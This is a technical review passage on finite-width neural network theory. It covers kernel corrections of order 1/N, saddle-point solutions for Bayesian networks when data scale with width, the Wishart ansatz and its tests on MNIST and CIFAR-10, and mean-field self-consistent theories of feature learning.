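In *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks* (2021), Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues argue that the formula for the kernel shift extends well beyond one hidden layer, to any quantity computed from the hidden layers, provided that the network has a Gaussian limit, a linear output layer and a squared error. One replaces C(x, x′) in the covariance by that quantity, and K(x, x′), the average of C(x, x′), by the quantity's average over random networks of finite width.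 With several outputs, their contributions add up. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues call the result a conjecture because the derivation doesn't bound the neglected terms, and they assume that P is much smaller than N.

For deep linear networks the covariances are easy to calculate. Let G be the matrix of input overlaps x_μ·x_ν/d, and suppose that T is close to zero and G is invertible. The average kernel of layer l is then

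⟨C⁽ˡ⁾⟩ = G + (l/N)(yyᵀ − G)

Each entry of the matrix yyᵀ is the product of two examples' labels, so it is positive when the labels have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. Each layer moves the kernel 1/N of the way from the similarity of the inputs to the similarity of the labels. With N = 1,000, the kernel has moved 1% of the way by the tenth layer.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested the nonzero-T version of the linear theory with noisy gradient descent on 5,000 MNIST images. In a network with two hidden layers, the change in the kernels fell as 1/N and was twice as large in the second layer as in the first, in close agreement with the theory.

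If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/N over layers up to l replaces l/N, so a narrow layer should change every kernel after it. In an experiment with three ReLU layers and 1,000 images, the middle layer stayed narrow while the others widened. The first layer's kernel approached its infinite-width value, but the kernels of the second and third layers kept a roughly constant deviation. This agrees with the prediction only qualitatively, because the covariance for ReLU networks has no closed form.

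### The kernel during gradient descent

Plain gradient descent calls for a different calculation because the result depends on the whole path of training. At finite width, the neural tangent kernel Θ moves along that path. With a learning rate of 1, the chain rule gives

dΘ(x₁, x₂)/dt = −Σ_μ O₃(x₁, x₂, x_μ) [f(x_μ) − y_μ]

O₃(x₁, x₂, x₃) = Σ_α (∂Θ(x₁, x₂)/∂θ_α)(∂f(x₃)/∂θ_α)

O₃ also changes, at a rate set by O₄, which is built from O₃ in the same way, and so on. Dyer and Gur-Ari used their counting rule to truncate this hierarchy. O₃ and O₄ are of order 1/N, while O₅ and O₆ are of order 1/N². To first order in 1/N, one can therefore set O₅ to zero and hold O₄ at its initial value. Three successive integrations then give O₃, Θ and the outputs, in that order.

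A network of N linear neurons with the single input x = 1 shows the pattern. Its output is f = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, and

Θ = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²), O₃ = 4f/N, O₄ = 4Θ/N, O₅ = 16f/N²

The equations for f and Θ have an exact solution, because Θ² − 4f²/N stays constant during training. If training starts at f = 0 and Θ = 2 and ends at f = y, the final kernel is

Θ = 2√(1 + y²/N) ≈ 2 + y²/N

At N = 100 and y = 1, the kernel rises from 2 to 2.01, and the first-order formula is nearly exact. At y = 10, the true value is 2.83, but the formula gives 3.

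Dyer and Gur-Ari's result that the kernel moves by order 1/N sharpened the earlier 1/√N bound from Jacot and colleagues, and it also covers stochastic gradient descent. The derivation assumes the unproved parts of the counting rule, a fixed training time, and a kernel that can be expanded in powers of that time.

Applying the hierarchy to a deep nonlinear network requires the statistics of Θ, O₃ and O₄ at the start of training. O₃ and O₄ are combinations of two sets of derivatives, the dNTK and the ddNTK. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) extended the diagrams for random outputs to all of these quantities. At order 1/N, ten functions of four inputs describe the fluctuations, and each obeys a recursion from layer to layer. The diagrams reduce the algebra considerably. The correction to the average NTK, whose recursion nobody had derived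 before, requires only five diagrams.

Guillen and colleagues solved the recursions numerically for the smooth activation GELU and compared the results at the fourth layer with averages over 100,000 random networks for the NTK and a million for the output kernel. The corrected kernels agreed closely with these averages from a width of about 20. For ReLU networks, they proved that the average of Θ(x, x) has no finite-width correction at any order, although Θ(x, x) still varies between draws. The average for two different inputs does have a correction. They also proved that critical initialization keeps the statistics of the NTK from growing exponentially with depth, and simulations of ReLU networks with up to 30 layers agreed. All of these tests used untrained networks, so they check the starting values in the equations of motion but not the predicted path of training.

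### Feature learning at order L/N

Roberts and Yaida built their account of feature learning on the same first-order equations. In the Bayesian case, they attribute the absence of feature learning at infinite width to a lack of correlation between layers, which means that observing an output gives no information about the layer below. At finite width the layers are correlated. Each layer adds to this correlation at critical initialization, so the relative change in the kernels is of order L/N for both Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

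A network with very small L/N behaves like a fixed kernel, and one with large L/N depends so strongly on its random starting weights that training becomes unreliable. Roberts and Yaida conclude that the best ratio is small but not zero.

They estimate it from the mutual information between two groups of outputs in a random network, which measures how much knowing one group reduces the uncertainty about the other. At infinite width the outputs are independent and it is zero. It first grows like (L/N)², but the next term, of order (L/N)³, is negative. The sum of the two terms peaks at

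L/N = 4 / [(20 + 3n)ν]

where n is the number of outputs and ν is 5 for ReLU, 2 for linear and 2/3 for tanh networks (one third of the excess kurtosis per unit of L/N). For ten outputs, this gives 0.016 for ReLU and 0.12 for tanh. At width 256, the best depth would be about 4 layers for ReLU and 31 for tanh.

This estimate deserves little confidence as a design rule. At the peak, the negative term is two thirds as large as the positive one, so the omitted terms are unlikely to be small. For ReLU networks, Hanin's log-normal formula shows that the peak comes from truncating the series. All the outputs on one input share a single random scale, and the spread of its logarithm grows without limit as L/N increases, so the exact mutual information does too. The criterion also doesn't involve labels or training, so even an exact maximum would not show which network learns a given task best.

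### Why a small 1/N is not enough

In the network of linear neurons above, the first-order formula failed at y = 10 even though the width was 100. The expansion parameter is y²/N because the labels multiply the correction. With P examples and labels of order one, the sum of squared labels is of order P.

The kernel formula for deep linear networks shows how small changes to a kernel's entries can add up to a large change in one eigenvalue. Suppose that N = 1,000 and that there are 1,000 nearly orthogonal inputs, so G is close to the identity matrix, with labels of +1 or −1. In the first layer, each entry of the kernel changes by at most about 0.001. But yyᵀ has one large eigenvalue, 1,000, in the direction of the label vector, so the kernel's eigenvalue in that direction rises from 1 to about 2. The first-order result is no longer reliable for a change of this size.

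Hanin and Zlokapa (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, combined this effect with that of depth. Earlier work had shown that a network of fixed depth behaves like a fixed kernel if P/N goes to zero, and that a network with a fixed number of examples does so if L/N goes to zero. They let N, L and P all grow, with the activation

φ(t) = t + ψt³/(3L)

Each layer is almost linear, but the total nonlinearity over L layers stays of order one and, unlike with tanh, the signal does not decay with depth. For typical data and T = 0, the condition for a fixed kernel is LP/N → 0. With N = 1,000, L = 10 and P = 100, for example, LP/N is 1 even though L/N is 0.01 and P/N is 0.1.

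When LP/N is small, the network is equivalent to regression with a kernel that depends on the data. The correction multiplies each input vector by

1 + c (LP/N) xᵀΣx

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs, c depends on ψ, and x has already passed through a fixed rescaling that the infinitely wide network applies. The factor is different for inputs along directions in which the data vary a lot. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another, this effect disappears, and the network behaves like a deep linear one on the rescaled inputs.

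To derive the precise formula, Hanin and Zlokapa assume that the jth largest variance in the data falls like j^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, and that the labels lie along a single direction whose rank by variance is far below P^(1/α), which is 100 for P = 1,000 and α = 1.5. Under these conditions, greater depth also makes the observed labels more probable under the model. The derivation has a physicist's level of rigour and requires fewer examples than input dimensions. MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, is far outside that range.

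Adding examples doesn't always strengthen the correction, however. Naveh and colleagues kept T fixed and found that the shift in the prediction grew in proportion to P for small training sets, peaked, and then fell as 1/P. The difference comes from the vector r, which is the Gaussian process's error on the training labels divided by T. Once the Gaussian process has enough examples to learn the target, r shrinks, and so does the correction. With T = 0 and fewer examples than dimensions, each example adds a new direction, so r does not shrink and the contributions of the labels keep adding up.

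### What first order leaves out of the test error

A first-order change in the kernel need not improve predictions at first order. In *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022) compared deep linear networks in which all layers learn with networks whose hidden weights are frozen at random values. A linear teacher generated the labels, the inputs were standard Gaussian vectors, and the training noise T was zero. They calculated the average test error with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and the results agreed well with simulations.

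For P smaller than d, the two kinds of network have the same test error at first order in LP/N. The first difference appears at second order. Without noise in the labels, and with L hidden layers of equal width, the advantage of learning all the layers is

(1 − P/d) × [L(L + 1)/(2σ²)] × (P/N)²

where σ² is the prior variance of the outputs, in units where the teacher's is 1. For one hidden layer with σ² = 1, P/d = 0.5 and P/N = 0.1, the fully trained network has an error of 1 and the advantage is about 0.005.

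The cancellation has a geometric reason. At T = 0, the network fits the training data exactly, so the labels can make some hidden weights more likely than others only through the directions that the training inputs span, while changes in the hidden weights affect the test error only through the remaining directions. The first-order shift is a covariance between these two kinds of fluctuation, which are uncorrelated at leading order for random weights with no preferred direction.

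An improvement over the infinite-width error at order 1/N is therefore not by itself evidence of feature learning, since a network with frozen random layers can show the same improvement. The hidden kernels of frozen and fully trained networks do differ at first order. In narrower networks, the errors can differ much more. If a hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are input dimensions, the frozen network's error diverges as P approaches that layer's width, while the fully trained network's error stays finite.

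## Saddle points when the data grow with the width

A first-order correction in 1/N fails once the training set is about as large as the width. Theorists study this case in the proportional regime, where the number of training examples P and the width N both go to infinity at a fixed ratio α = P/N. The penalty in the action for moving the hidden layer, of order N, is then comparable to the gain from fitting the labels, of order P. The saddle-point method finds the balance between them.

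### The method on an ordinary integral

Take the integral ∫ exp(−N S(q)) dq for large N. Where S is 0.1 above its minimum, the integrand at N = 100 is smaller than at its peak by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Almost all of the integral therefore comes from a narrow region around the minimum q*, where S is close to a parabola, and the Gaussian integral over that parabola gives

∫ exp(−N S(q)) dq ≈ exp(−N S(q*)) √(2π / (N S″(q*)))

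The factorial is a good test of the saddle-point approximation. It equals ∫ tᴺ e⁻ᵗ dt from zero to infinity, and substituting t = Nq turns this into N^(N+1) ∫ exp(−N(q − ln q)) dq. The function q − ln q has its minimum at q = 1, where its value and its second derivative are both 1. Expanding to second order around this minimum gives Stirling's formula, N! ≈ √(2πN) (N/e)ᴺ. At N = 10 the formula gives 3,598,696 instead of 3,628,800, an error of 0.8%.

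The name "saddle point" comes from the integrand's shape in the complex plane, where it has a maximum at q* along the real axis but a minimum there in the imaginary direction. For neural networks, the useful part is usually the position of q*. Training data add a term of order N to the exponent, which moves q*. In perturbation theory, we look for the new position using a power series around the old one, whereas in the saddle-point method we solve for it directly.

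### A linear network solved by hand

A network with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity and the same random weights as before computes f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ·x. This function is always linear in x, but it contains products of weights, so its prior is not Gaussian at finite width.

Now fix the output weights aᵢ. The output is then a sum of Gaussian variables, so f is exactly Gaussian, with kernel QK, where

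K(x, x′) = x·x′/d and Q = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ²

All the non-Gaussian behaviour comes from a single random number Q, the normalized squared length of the output weights. Q has mean 1 and variance 2/N. Its probability density is proportional to exp(−(N/2)(Q − ln Q)), up to a factor 1/Q that does not matter at large N. The function Q − ln Q also appears in the exponent of the integral for the factorial.

Suppose the labels contain no noise, and the P training inputs are linearly independent, which requires P ≤ d. The probability of the labels for a given Q is a Gaussian with covariance QK, so

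ln p(y | Q) = −(P/2) ln Q − yᵀK⁻¹y/(2Q) + constant

Write r = yᵀK⁻¹y/P. Labels drawn from the infinitely wide network have r close to 1, and doubling the labels multiplies r by four. After training, the density of Q is proportional to exp(−(N/2) S(Q)) with

S(Q) = Q − ln Q + α ln Q + αr/Q

Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by Q² gives

Q² − (1 − α)Q − αr = 0

The positive root is Q = ½[(1 − α) + √((1 − α)² + 4αr)]. It equals 1 at α = 0 and √r at α = 1, and tends to r when P is much larger than N. The limit r is the value of Q that makes the labels most probable, so α determines how far Q moves from its prior value of 1 towards r.

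### Where the power series gives out

Expanding the root in powers of α gives 1 + α(r − 1) at first order, the kind of answer that the 1/N corrections to the posterior provide. For r = 4, meaning labels twice as large as the prior expects, the series begins

Q = 1 + 3α − 12α² + 84α³ − 732α⁴ + …

| α = P/N | First order | Fourth order | Saddle point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.126 | 1.127 |
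| 0.5 | 2.5 | −35.75 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 4 | −656 | 2 |

At α = 0.05, extra terms help. At α = 0.5 they make the answer absurd, since Q cannot be negative.

The reason is the square root in the solution, because the expression under it vanishes at α = −(√r − √(r − 1))², which is −0.072 for r = 4. No real network has a negative α, but a power series around zero converges only as far as the nearest such point in either direction. At N = 1,000 the series therefore fails beyond about 72 training examples, however many terms one computes. This limit shrinks as the labels get larger, like 1/(4r) for large r.

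The saddle point also has a small error at finite N. With N = 100, P = 50 and r = 4, the exact mean of the density of Q is 1.691, and the saddle point gives 1.686.

At N = 1,000, Q has a prior standard deviation of 0.045, so a value of 1.69 lies 15 standard deviations above the prior mean. The first-order formula relies on a straight-line approximation that does not hold over such a wide range.

### What rescaling does to predictions

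For a given Q, the trained network is a Gaussian process with kernel QK and no noise. In the regression formulas, Q cancels from the mean and multiplies the variance, so the average prediction is the same at every width and only the uncertainty changes. If the labels contain noise of variance T, the mean does depend on Q, but the infinite-width formula gives the same mean when T is replaced by T/Q.

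This is a very limited kind of feature learning, and yet the hidden layer does change. With a fixed set of output weights, a short Gaussian calculation gives the average hidden kernel on the training inputs:

⟨C⟩ = (1 − 1/N) K + yyᵀ/(NQ)

Setting Q = 1 recovers the first-order formula for deep linear networks at their first layer. With 1,000 nearly orthogonal inputs, a width of 1,000 and labels of ±2, the kernel's eigenvalue along the label vector rises from 1 to 5 under the first-order formula, but only to 3 at the saddle point, where Q = 2.

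The change in C does not affect the average prediction because the kernel at new inputs changes in the same way. The kernel between a new input x₀ and a training input x_μ gains y_μ f̄(x₀)/(NQ), where f̄(x₀) is the network's average prediction. The hidden layer comes to represent what the network already predicts, and regression on that representation gives the same prediction. Helias and colleagues present this scaling approach alongside a second one, in which the kernel can change direction as well as size.

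### Deeper linear networks

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved the case of L hidden layers. They integrated out the weights one layer at a time, starting at the output. Each step leaves a problem of the same form for the layers below, with the kernel multiplied by a number. If every layer has width N and weight variance σ_w² = 1, that number ends up as Q = uᴸ, where

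1 − u = α(1 − r/uᴸ)

For L = 1 this is the quadratic equation above. With r = 4 and α = 0.5, Q is 1.69 for one hidden layer, 2.10 for two and 3.21 for ten, and tends to 4 as the depth grows. The labels move Q closer to r in deeper networks. The average prediction still does not depend on width or depth.

The test error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance, so in these networks the effect of width depends only on r. If r is above 1, a finite network has a larger variance than an infinite one, and widening it reduces the error, whereas if r is below 1, widening it increases the error. Li and Sompolinsky found both patterns in simulations, as the theory predicts.

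They also found that the data can stabilize a deep network. An infinitely wide linear network multiplies the variance by σ_w² in each layer, so ten hidden layers with σ_w² = 1.5 multiply it by about 58. At finite α, Q approaches a finite value as depth increases, provided that σ_w²(1 − α) < 1, which for σ_w² = 1.5 means α > 1/3.

When P > N, the output weights alone can no longer fit the labels, so the hidden weights have to change. But the equation for Q holds on both sides of α = 1, and the test error varies smoothly as α crosses 1.

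Li and Sompolinsky's derivation is exact in the limit by the standards of theoretical physics. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, proved an exact formula for the noiseless posterior in terms of Meijer G-functions. It holds for any depth, any layer widths and any training set of linearly independent inputs.

When the depth and the training set are both large but much smaller than the width, they proved that the posterior depends on these three numbers only through the effective depth λ = LP/N, the ratio that also controls weakly nonlinear networks. They offer an intuition for it. A product of L random N × N matrices behaves roughly like a matrix of rank N/L, so λ compares the number of examples with the number of directions the prior really has. In this regime Li and Sompolinsky's equation reduces to

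ln Q = λ(r/Q − 1)

For r = 4 and λ = 1, Q is 2.22. As λ grows, Q tends to r. A very deep network with a generic prior therefore has the same posterior as a shallow network with a prior variance tuned to the data.

Hanin and Zlokapa take this as a reason to prefer deeper networks. When the width is proportional to P, the labels are most probable under networks whose depth is a certain multiple of their width, and exponentially less probable under much shallower ones. The argument is sound for linear networks, but depth doesn't add to the functions that a linear network can represent. It improves only the estimate of how uncertain the predictions are in directions that the training inputs do not span.

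### Nonlinear networks

With a nonlinear activation, fixing the output weights no longer makes f Gaussian, but Pacelli and colleagues (2023) recovered the same structure for one hidden layer by a different argument. Their calculation requires the distribution of sums Σ_μ v_μ φ(w·x_μ), which add one neuron's responses to all the training examples, weighted by coefficients v_μ. If P is large and no few examples dominate, such a sum should be nearly Gaussian by a central limit theorem over examples instead of neurons. Under this approximation, the nonlinear network behaves like the linear one with x·x′/d replaced by the nonlinear network's infinite-width kernel, and the labels again only rescale that kernel.

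That step is an assumption. There are theorems about sums of this type, but *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) describes the justification as informal. The justification for deeper networks was even weaker. Li and Sompolinsky had simply put the ReLU kernel into their formulas for linear networks, which worked for about 100 examples and fewer than five layers.

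Baglioni and colleagues proposed the equivalent Wishart ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form for an answer) to explain why it works. In a linear layer, the kernel is C = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ, where hᵢ is the vector of neuron i's preactivations on the training inputs. For a fixed layer below, these vectors are independent Gaussians, so C has a Wishart distribution. For any fixed vector v, the ratio of vᵀCv to its average then has exactly the distribution of Q above, so along any one direction C looks like the average kernel times a random number.

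The ansatz is that nonlinear layers fluctuate in the same way. Each layer l then contributes one random factor q_l. The output kernel becomes QK⁽ᴸ⁾, where K⁽ᴸ⁾ is the infinite-width kernel and Q = q₁q₂…q_L, and the factors minimize

S = Σ_l (q_l − ln q_l) + (1/N) ln det(I + QK⁽ᴸ⁾/T) + (1/N) yᵀ(QK⁽ᴸ⁾ + T·I)⁻¹y

If all the layers have the same width, the factors are equal at the minimum, so a single number describes the whole effect of finite width. The minimization is rigorous given the ansatz and the assumption that the last two terms converge as the data set grows. The ansatz is exact for linear networks but unproved for nonlinear ones.

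Baglioni and colleagues first checked it on untrained networks by measuring how fast the probability of an unusual Q falls off. This matters because training pushes Q far into the tail of its prior. For erf networks with three and five hidden layers, the measured curves were close to the prediction and far from a Gaussian, although on real images large values of Q were slightly rarer than predicted. ReLU networks deviated more, and in the opposite direction.

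### Agreement with sampled posteriors

The main tests compared the theory with networks sampled from the posterior by Langevin training and by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a faster sampler that gives the weights momentum. The networks had 200 neurons per layer and up to about ten hidden layers, with α up to 2.5 and T = 0.1. They learned to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10, or to fit a linear function of Gaussian inputs.

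Baglioni and colleagues measured how much of the mean-square gap between the infinite-width prediction and the sampled networks the theory explained. Averaged over the three data sets, the share was 99% for the training error and 95% for the test error of erf networks, and 98% and 97% for ReLU. These averages give most weight to the cases where the infinite-width theory does worst, so they do not guarantee accuracy at each point. But the infinite-width theory often misses even the trend with depth, and a correction of one number per network fixes most of this.

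For ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs, the test error crossed the infinite-width curve at about three hidden layers. A first-order correction proportional to LP/N cannot explain this crossing, because it has the same sign at every depth.

With several outputs, Q becomes a matrix that mixes them. For networks with one to five hidden layers on all ten classes of FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the predicted squared error on test images was within 5% of the sampled value. When the networks were trained as classifiers, extra depth raised training accuracy from 93% to over 99% but lowered test accuracy from 75% to 73.5%, and the theory reproduced both trends.

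In convolutional networks, Q is a matrix that reweights pairs of paths through the image patches. This reweighting changes the average prediction even without noise, because the pairs no longer share a common factor that cancels. In tests with 500 training images, the theory captured much of the shift on individual images, though it overestimated many of the shifts in the ten-class problem. The restriction to a single number therefore comes partly from the fully connected design.

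The theory was also accurate under mean-field scaling, where the hidden layers change a great deal. Baglioni and colleagues trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers on 1,000 images of cars and planes. In the widest networks, with 4,000 neurons per layer, the last hidden kernel had separated into clear blocks by class. The theory's kernel had no such blocks and was only rescaled by a factor Q of about 240, but the theory still predicted the test error well. The linear network shows how this is possible, because in that case a rescaled output kernel and a hidden kernel with an added yyᵀ term describe the same trained network.

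Mean-field scaling also gave a lower test error than standard scaling, almost entirely because the variance was smaller. The error of the average prediction hardly changed, so a block-shaped hidden kernel is poor evidence that a network has learned better features for its task.

### Where the ansatz fails

The predictions failed in two ways, both when depth and α were large. In the first, accuracy declined gradually. On Gaussian inputs with α = 2.5, the predictions worsened beyond about three hidden layers, and the predicted test error for erf networks was off by as much as 5–8%. Small errors in each layer's fluctuations probably accumulate.

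The second failure is a sudden drop in the training and test errors at six hidden layers, where the theory predicted a smooth curve. It occurred with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, at α = 2.5 and T = 0.01. The drop grew sharper when the width and the training set increased together, so it is not an artefact of small networks. It also appeared with four different samplers.

Each sampling run first settled on a plateau that matched the theory, then moved to a state with lower error, in some cases only after millions of steps. The theory thus describes a metastable state, and Baglioni and colleagues know of no mechanism that explains the transition out of it. A shorter run would have counted as a success for the theory, so this way of testing it can mislead.

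### When the examples are as numerous as the weights

Camilli and colleagues (2025) proved that when P is proportional to N, a deep nonlinear network learning from a random "teacher" network does no better than a linear model, up to an error of order L/√N. A fully connected network needs more examples than this to learn more from such a teacher.

In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) studied networks with widths proportional to d, trained on order d² examples. The number of examples is then comparable to the number of weights, which they call near interpolation. The inputs are Gaussian and the teacher has random weights. The student has the same architecture and is given the distribution of the teacher's weights, but not their values. Bayesian learning therefore achieves the lowest average error possible.

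With about d² examples, a fixed kernel can learn only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. A student network can learn the parts of every degree at once if its neurons line up with the teacher's, which is possible because the teacher has only about d² weights. Barbier and colleagues call this alignment specialisation.

Rescaling a fixed kernel cannot describe this, because the kernel contains no information about individual neurons. The theory for one hidden layer instead needs one order parameter for how well the student has learned the quadratic part. It also needs another for each group of neurons with the same output weight, to measure their overlap with the teacher's neurons. Barbier and colleagues found the saddle point by combining the replica method with an integral over rotations of large matrices.

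The solution has two phases. Below a critical value of P/d², the student's overlaps with the teacher's neurons are zero, and the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher's function. Above this value, neurons begin to specialise, starting with those that have the largest output weights. For tanh networks, whose function has no quadratic part, the test error stays flat until the transition and then drops suddenly. With two hidden layers, the first can specialise with less data than the second, and deeper teachers are harder to learn.

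Sampling experiments with d = 200 and 100 hidden neurons matched the predicted errors when the sampler started at the teacher's weights. In a related test with 75 hidden neurons, the specialised network beat a model with frozen random hidden weights and about three times as many parameters.

When started from random weights instead, the sampler quickly reached the error of the unspecialised solution and stayed there. When the output weights took only a few discrete values, the time to escape grew exponentially with d. Adam, a standard training algorithm, had the same difficulty. The tests were inconclusive for Gaussian output weights. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) had already warned that practical algorithms may fail to find the specialised solution, in an earlier paper on networks with one hidden layer, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*.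 This plateau resembles the metastable state on CIFAR-10, but that state appeared with far fewer than d² examples, so the same explanation may not apply.

Most of this theory remains unproved. It assumes that the outputs of the teacher and of sampled students on a new input are jointly Gaussian, which simulations support to within about 1.5%. It also assumes that each student neuron aligns with at most one teacher neuron, and that the order parameters settle to fixed values in the limit. For one hidden layer, Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the result is exact if the activation has no quadratic part, and they have a partial proof for a special case. For three or more hidden layers, they are confident it is exact, but they had to assume that the activation has no linear part either, which rules out all the standard choices.

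If the activation has a quadratic part, as ReLU does, the matrix integral may involve an approximation. The theory can be checked against rigorous results for purely quadratic activations. In that case it appears to predict specialisation in networks narrower than their input, but the exact solution has none. The two solutions differ by at most about 1% in the quantity that the theory maximizes, so Barbier and colleagues cannot tell whether the error comes from the theory or from the numerical solution of its equations.

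## Mean-field theories in which the kernel learns

Under standard scaling, a linear network needs a training set comparable to its width N before the labels can change its kernel noticeably. Mean-field scaling removes this condition. It divides the output by a further √N, so the untrained network's output kernel is K₀/N, where K₀ is the kernel under standard scaling.

The previous section's equation for Q, the normalized squared length of the output weights, was Q² − (1 − α)Q − αr = 0, with α = P/N and r = yᵀK⁻¹y/P. Putting K₀/N in place of K turns αr into s = yᵀK₀⁻¹y, which does not depend on the width. If P is much smaller than N, the remaining α is negligible, and

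Q² − Q − s = 0

For s = 2, the solution is Q = 2. Widening the network reduces the random variation of Q around 2 but does not bring Q back to 1, its value before training. The average hidden kernel on the training inputs becomes K₀ + yyᵀ/Q, so its entries change by order one.

The saddle point itself has moved here, so the change persists at infinite width, whereas a 1/N correction to the Gaussian theory would vanish. The power series around the untrained network diverges for s above 1/4, so its range is limited, like that of the series in the previous section.

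### Each neuron and the error left by the others

The same result follows from looking at one neuron at a time. Each neuron supplies only about 1/N of the output, so it has almost no effect on the network's error and responds to the error left by all the others. A solution is self-consistent if the neurons, each responding to a given error, together produce that same error.

Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning in some CNNs*. For one hidden layer with mean-field scaling and noise variance T/N, the calculation has four steps.

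1. Guess the scaled error on each training example, t_μ = (y_μ − f̄(x_μ))/T, where f̄ is the average prediction. This ratio stays finite as T goes to zero.

2. Find the distribution of one neuron's input weights, which is proportional to exp(−S(w)) with

S(w) = (d/2)|w|² − ½ [Σ_μ t_μ φ(w·x_μ)]²

The first term comes from the prior. The second makes a neuron more probable if its activations correlate with the errors. The sign of the correlation does not matter, because the output weight can have either sign.

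3. Average over this distribution to get the adapted kernel, K(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)].

4. Use this kernel in the regression formula, which gives t = (K + T·I)⁻¹ y and the prediction f̄(x₀) = Σ_μ K(x₀, x_μ) t_μ. If this t differs from the guess, adjust the guess and repeat.

For a linear network, the sum in S(w) is w·v, where v = Σ_μ t_μ x_μ. The variance of the weights along v rises from 1/d to 1/(d − |v|²) and stays at 1/d in every direction perpendicular to v. The hidden layer becomes more sensitive to inputs along v, the direction in which the errors point, so the kernel changes direction as well as size.

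Suppose there is one training example with K₀ = 1, y² = 2 and T = 0, which makes s = 2. The adapted kernel is K = 1/(1 − t²). The self-consistent solution is t = 0.71, where the kernel is 2 and the regression formula returns 1.41/2 = 0.71. This agrees with K₀ + y²/Q = 2. If each neuron instead responded to the whole label, as though the others had not changed, t would be 1.41 and K would be negative, which is impossible. Feeding each answer back in as the next guess does not converge here. A guess of 0.5 returns 1.06, and later guesses swing further away, so a numerical solver has to take smaller steps.

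These equations become exact as N goes to infinity with P fixed. Under standard scaling with P proportional to N, the product t_μt_ν in S(w) becomes (t_μt_ν − [(K + T·I)⁻¹]_μν)/N. Helias and colleagues show that, for two different examples, the numerator is the average product of their errors, divided by T². The first-order formula for the kernel shift contains the same expression, evaluated with the untrained kernel. First-order perturbation theory is therefore one pass around the loop, with the neurons' response approximated as linear.

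### Approximating one neuron

For a nonlinear activation, the average in step 3 usually has no closed form. Seroussi and colleagues replaced exp(−S) with the Gaussian that fits it best. This works well for erf neurons with high-dimensional inputs, because the nonlinearity enters S mainly through |w|², which is a sum over d weights and so hardly fluctuates.

Ringel and colleagues checked the approximation on erf networks with 1,000 filters and a target made of a linear function plus a small cubic part. The kernel's component along the teacher direction grew by nearly the same factor as in linear networks, and the networks learned nearly the same share of the target. These tests used output weights between the two scalings. Under full mean-field scaling, a neuron's weight along the teacher direction can become as large as all its other weights combined. Then |w|² fluctuates strongly, and the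 approximation is no longer justified.

Fischer and colleagues used a different method to study critical feature learning. As Helias and colleagues present it, the method describes the random fluctuations of the hidden kernel by their mean and covariance only, but solves the resulting equation self-consistently. These fluctuations build up from layer to layer at critical initialization, so deep networks near that point should adapt most easily.

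For the one-example linear network, this approximation gives K = 1 + t² = 1 + 2/K². The table compares the results:

| Method | Hidden kernel (1 before training) |
|---|---|
| First-order perturbation theory | 3 |
| Self-consistent, with mean and covariance only | 1.70 |
| Full self-consistent equations | 2 |

Self-consistency removes most of the first-order error, and the rest comes from the neglected higher cumulants. For small labels all three methods agree.

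### When one scale factor is enough

In the linear network, the rescaled kernel QK₀ and the adapted hidden kernel K₀ + yyᵀ/Q give the same average prediction. *From Kernels to Features* (Rubin, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) connects the two descriptions more generally. Under standard scaling with P proportional to N, the adaptive equations need a correction for fluctuations around the saddle point. Ringel and colleagues report that the leading correction accounts for much of the remaining difference.

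For nonlinear networks, the two approaches can give different estimates of how many examples a task requires. The rescaling theory assumes that the sum Σ_μ t_μ φ(w·x_μ) is a Gaussian variable when w is random, which is true if the sum is a linear function of w. Ringel and colleagues identified a case where this assumption fails, in which the target depends on the input only through w*·x and contains a linear and a cubic part. Once the network has learned the linear part, the remaining errors are cubic. The sum is then roughly proportional to (w·w*)³, which is far from Gaussian.

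A rescaled kernel still weights all directions equally, so it needs about d³ examples to learn the cubic part. The adapted kernel grows along w* as the network learns the linear part. If the variance of the weights along w* grows by a factor D, the kernel's eigenvalue for the cubic function of w*·x grows by about D³. Learning the linear part therefore helps the network learn the cubic part, an effect known as assisted or staircase learning. Baglioni and colleagues found that rescaling worked under mean-field scaling, but their tests may have had too few examples to reach this regime.

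### Convolutional networks

An early test of a self-consistent theory used convolutional networks, where feature learning makes a difference even without a nonlinearity. Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *A self-consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, described a trained finite network as Gaussian process regression on shifted labels. The shift is

Δy(x) = Σ_r (1/(r − 1)!) Σ κ_r(x, x_μ, x_ν, …) t_μ t_ν …

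where κ_r is the rth cumulant of the untrained network's outputs, r runs from 3 upwards, and the inner sum runs over all choices of r − 1 training inputs. The errors t come from regression on y − Δy, so the shift appears on both sides. The fourth cumulant, evaluated with the unshifted errors, gives the cubic term of the first-order formula.

They tested the theory on linear networks that cut each input into non-overlapping patches and apply the same filters to every patch. The number of filters, or channels, corresponds to the width N. The labels came from a teacher network with a single filter. The inputs had 15, 30 or 60 patches, each containing as many numbers as there were patches, and the training sets had 62, 200 and 650 examples. In the largest case, the input had 3,600 dimensions but the teacher had only 120 weights.

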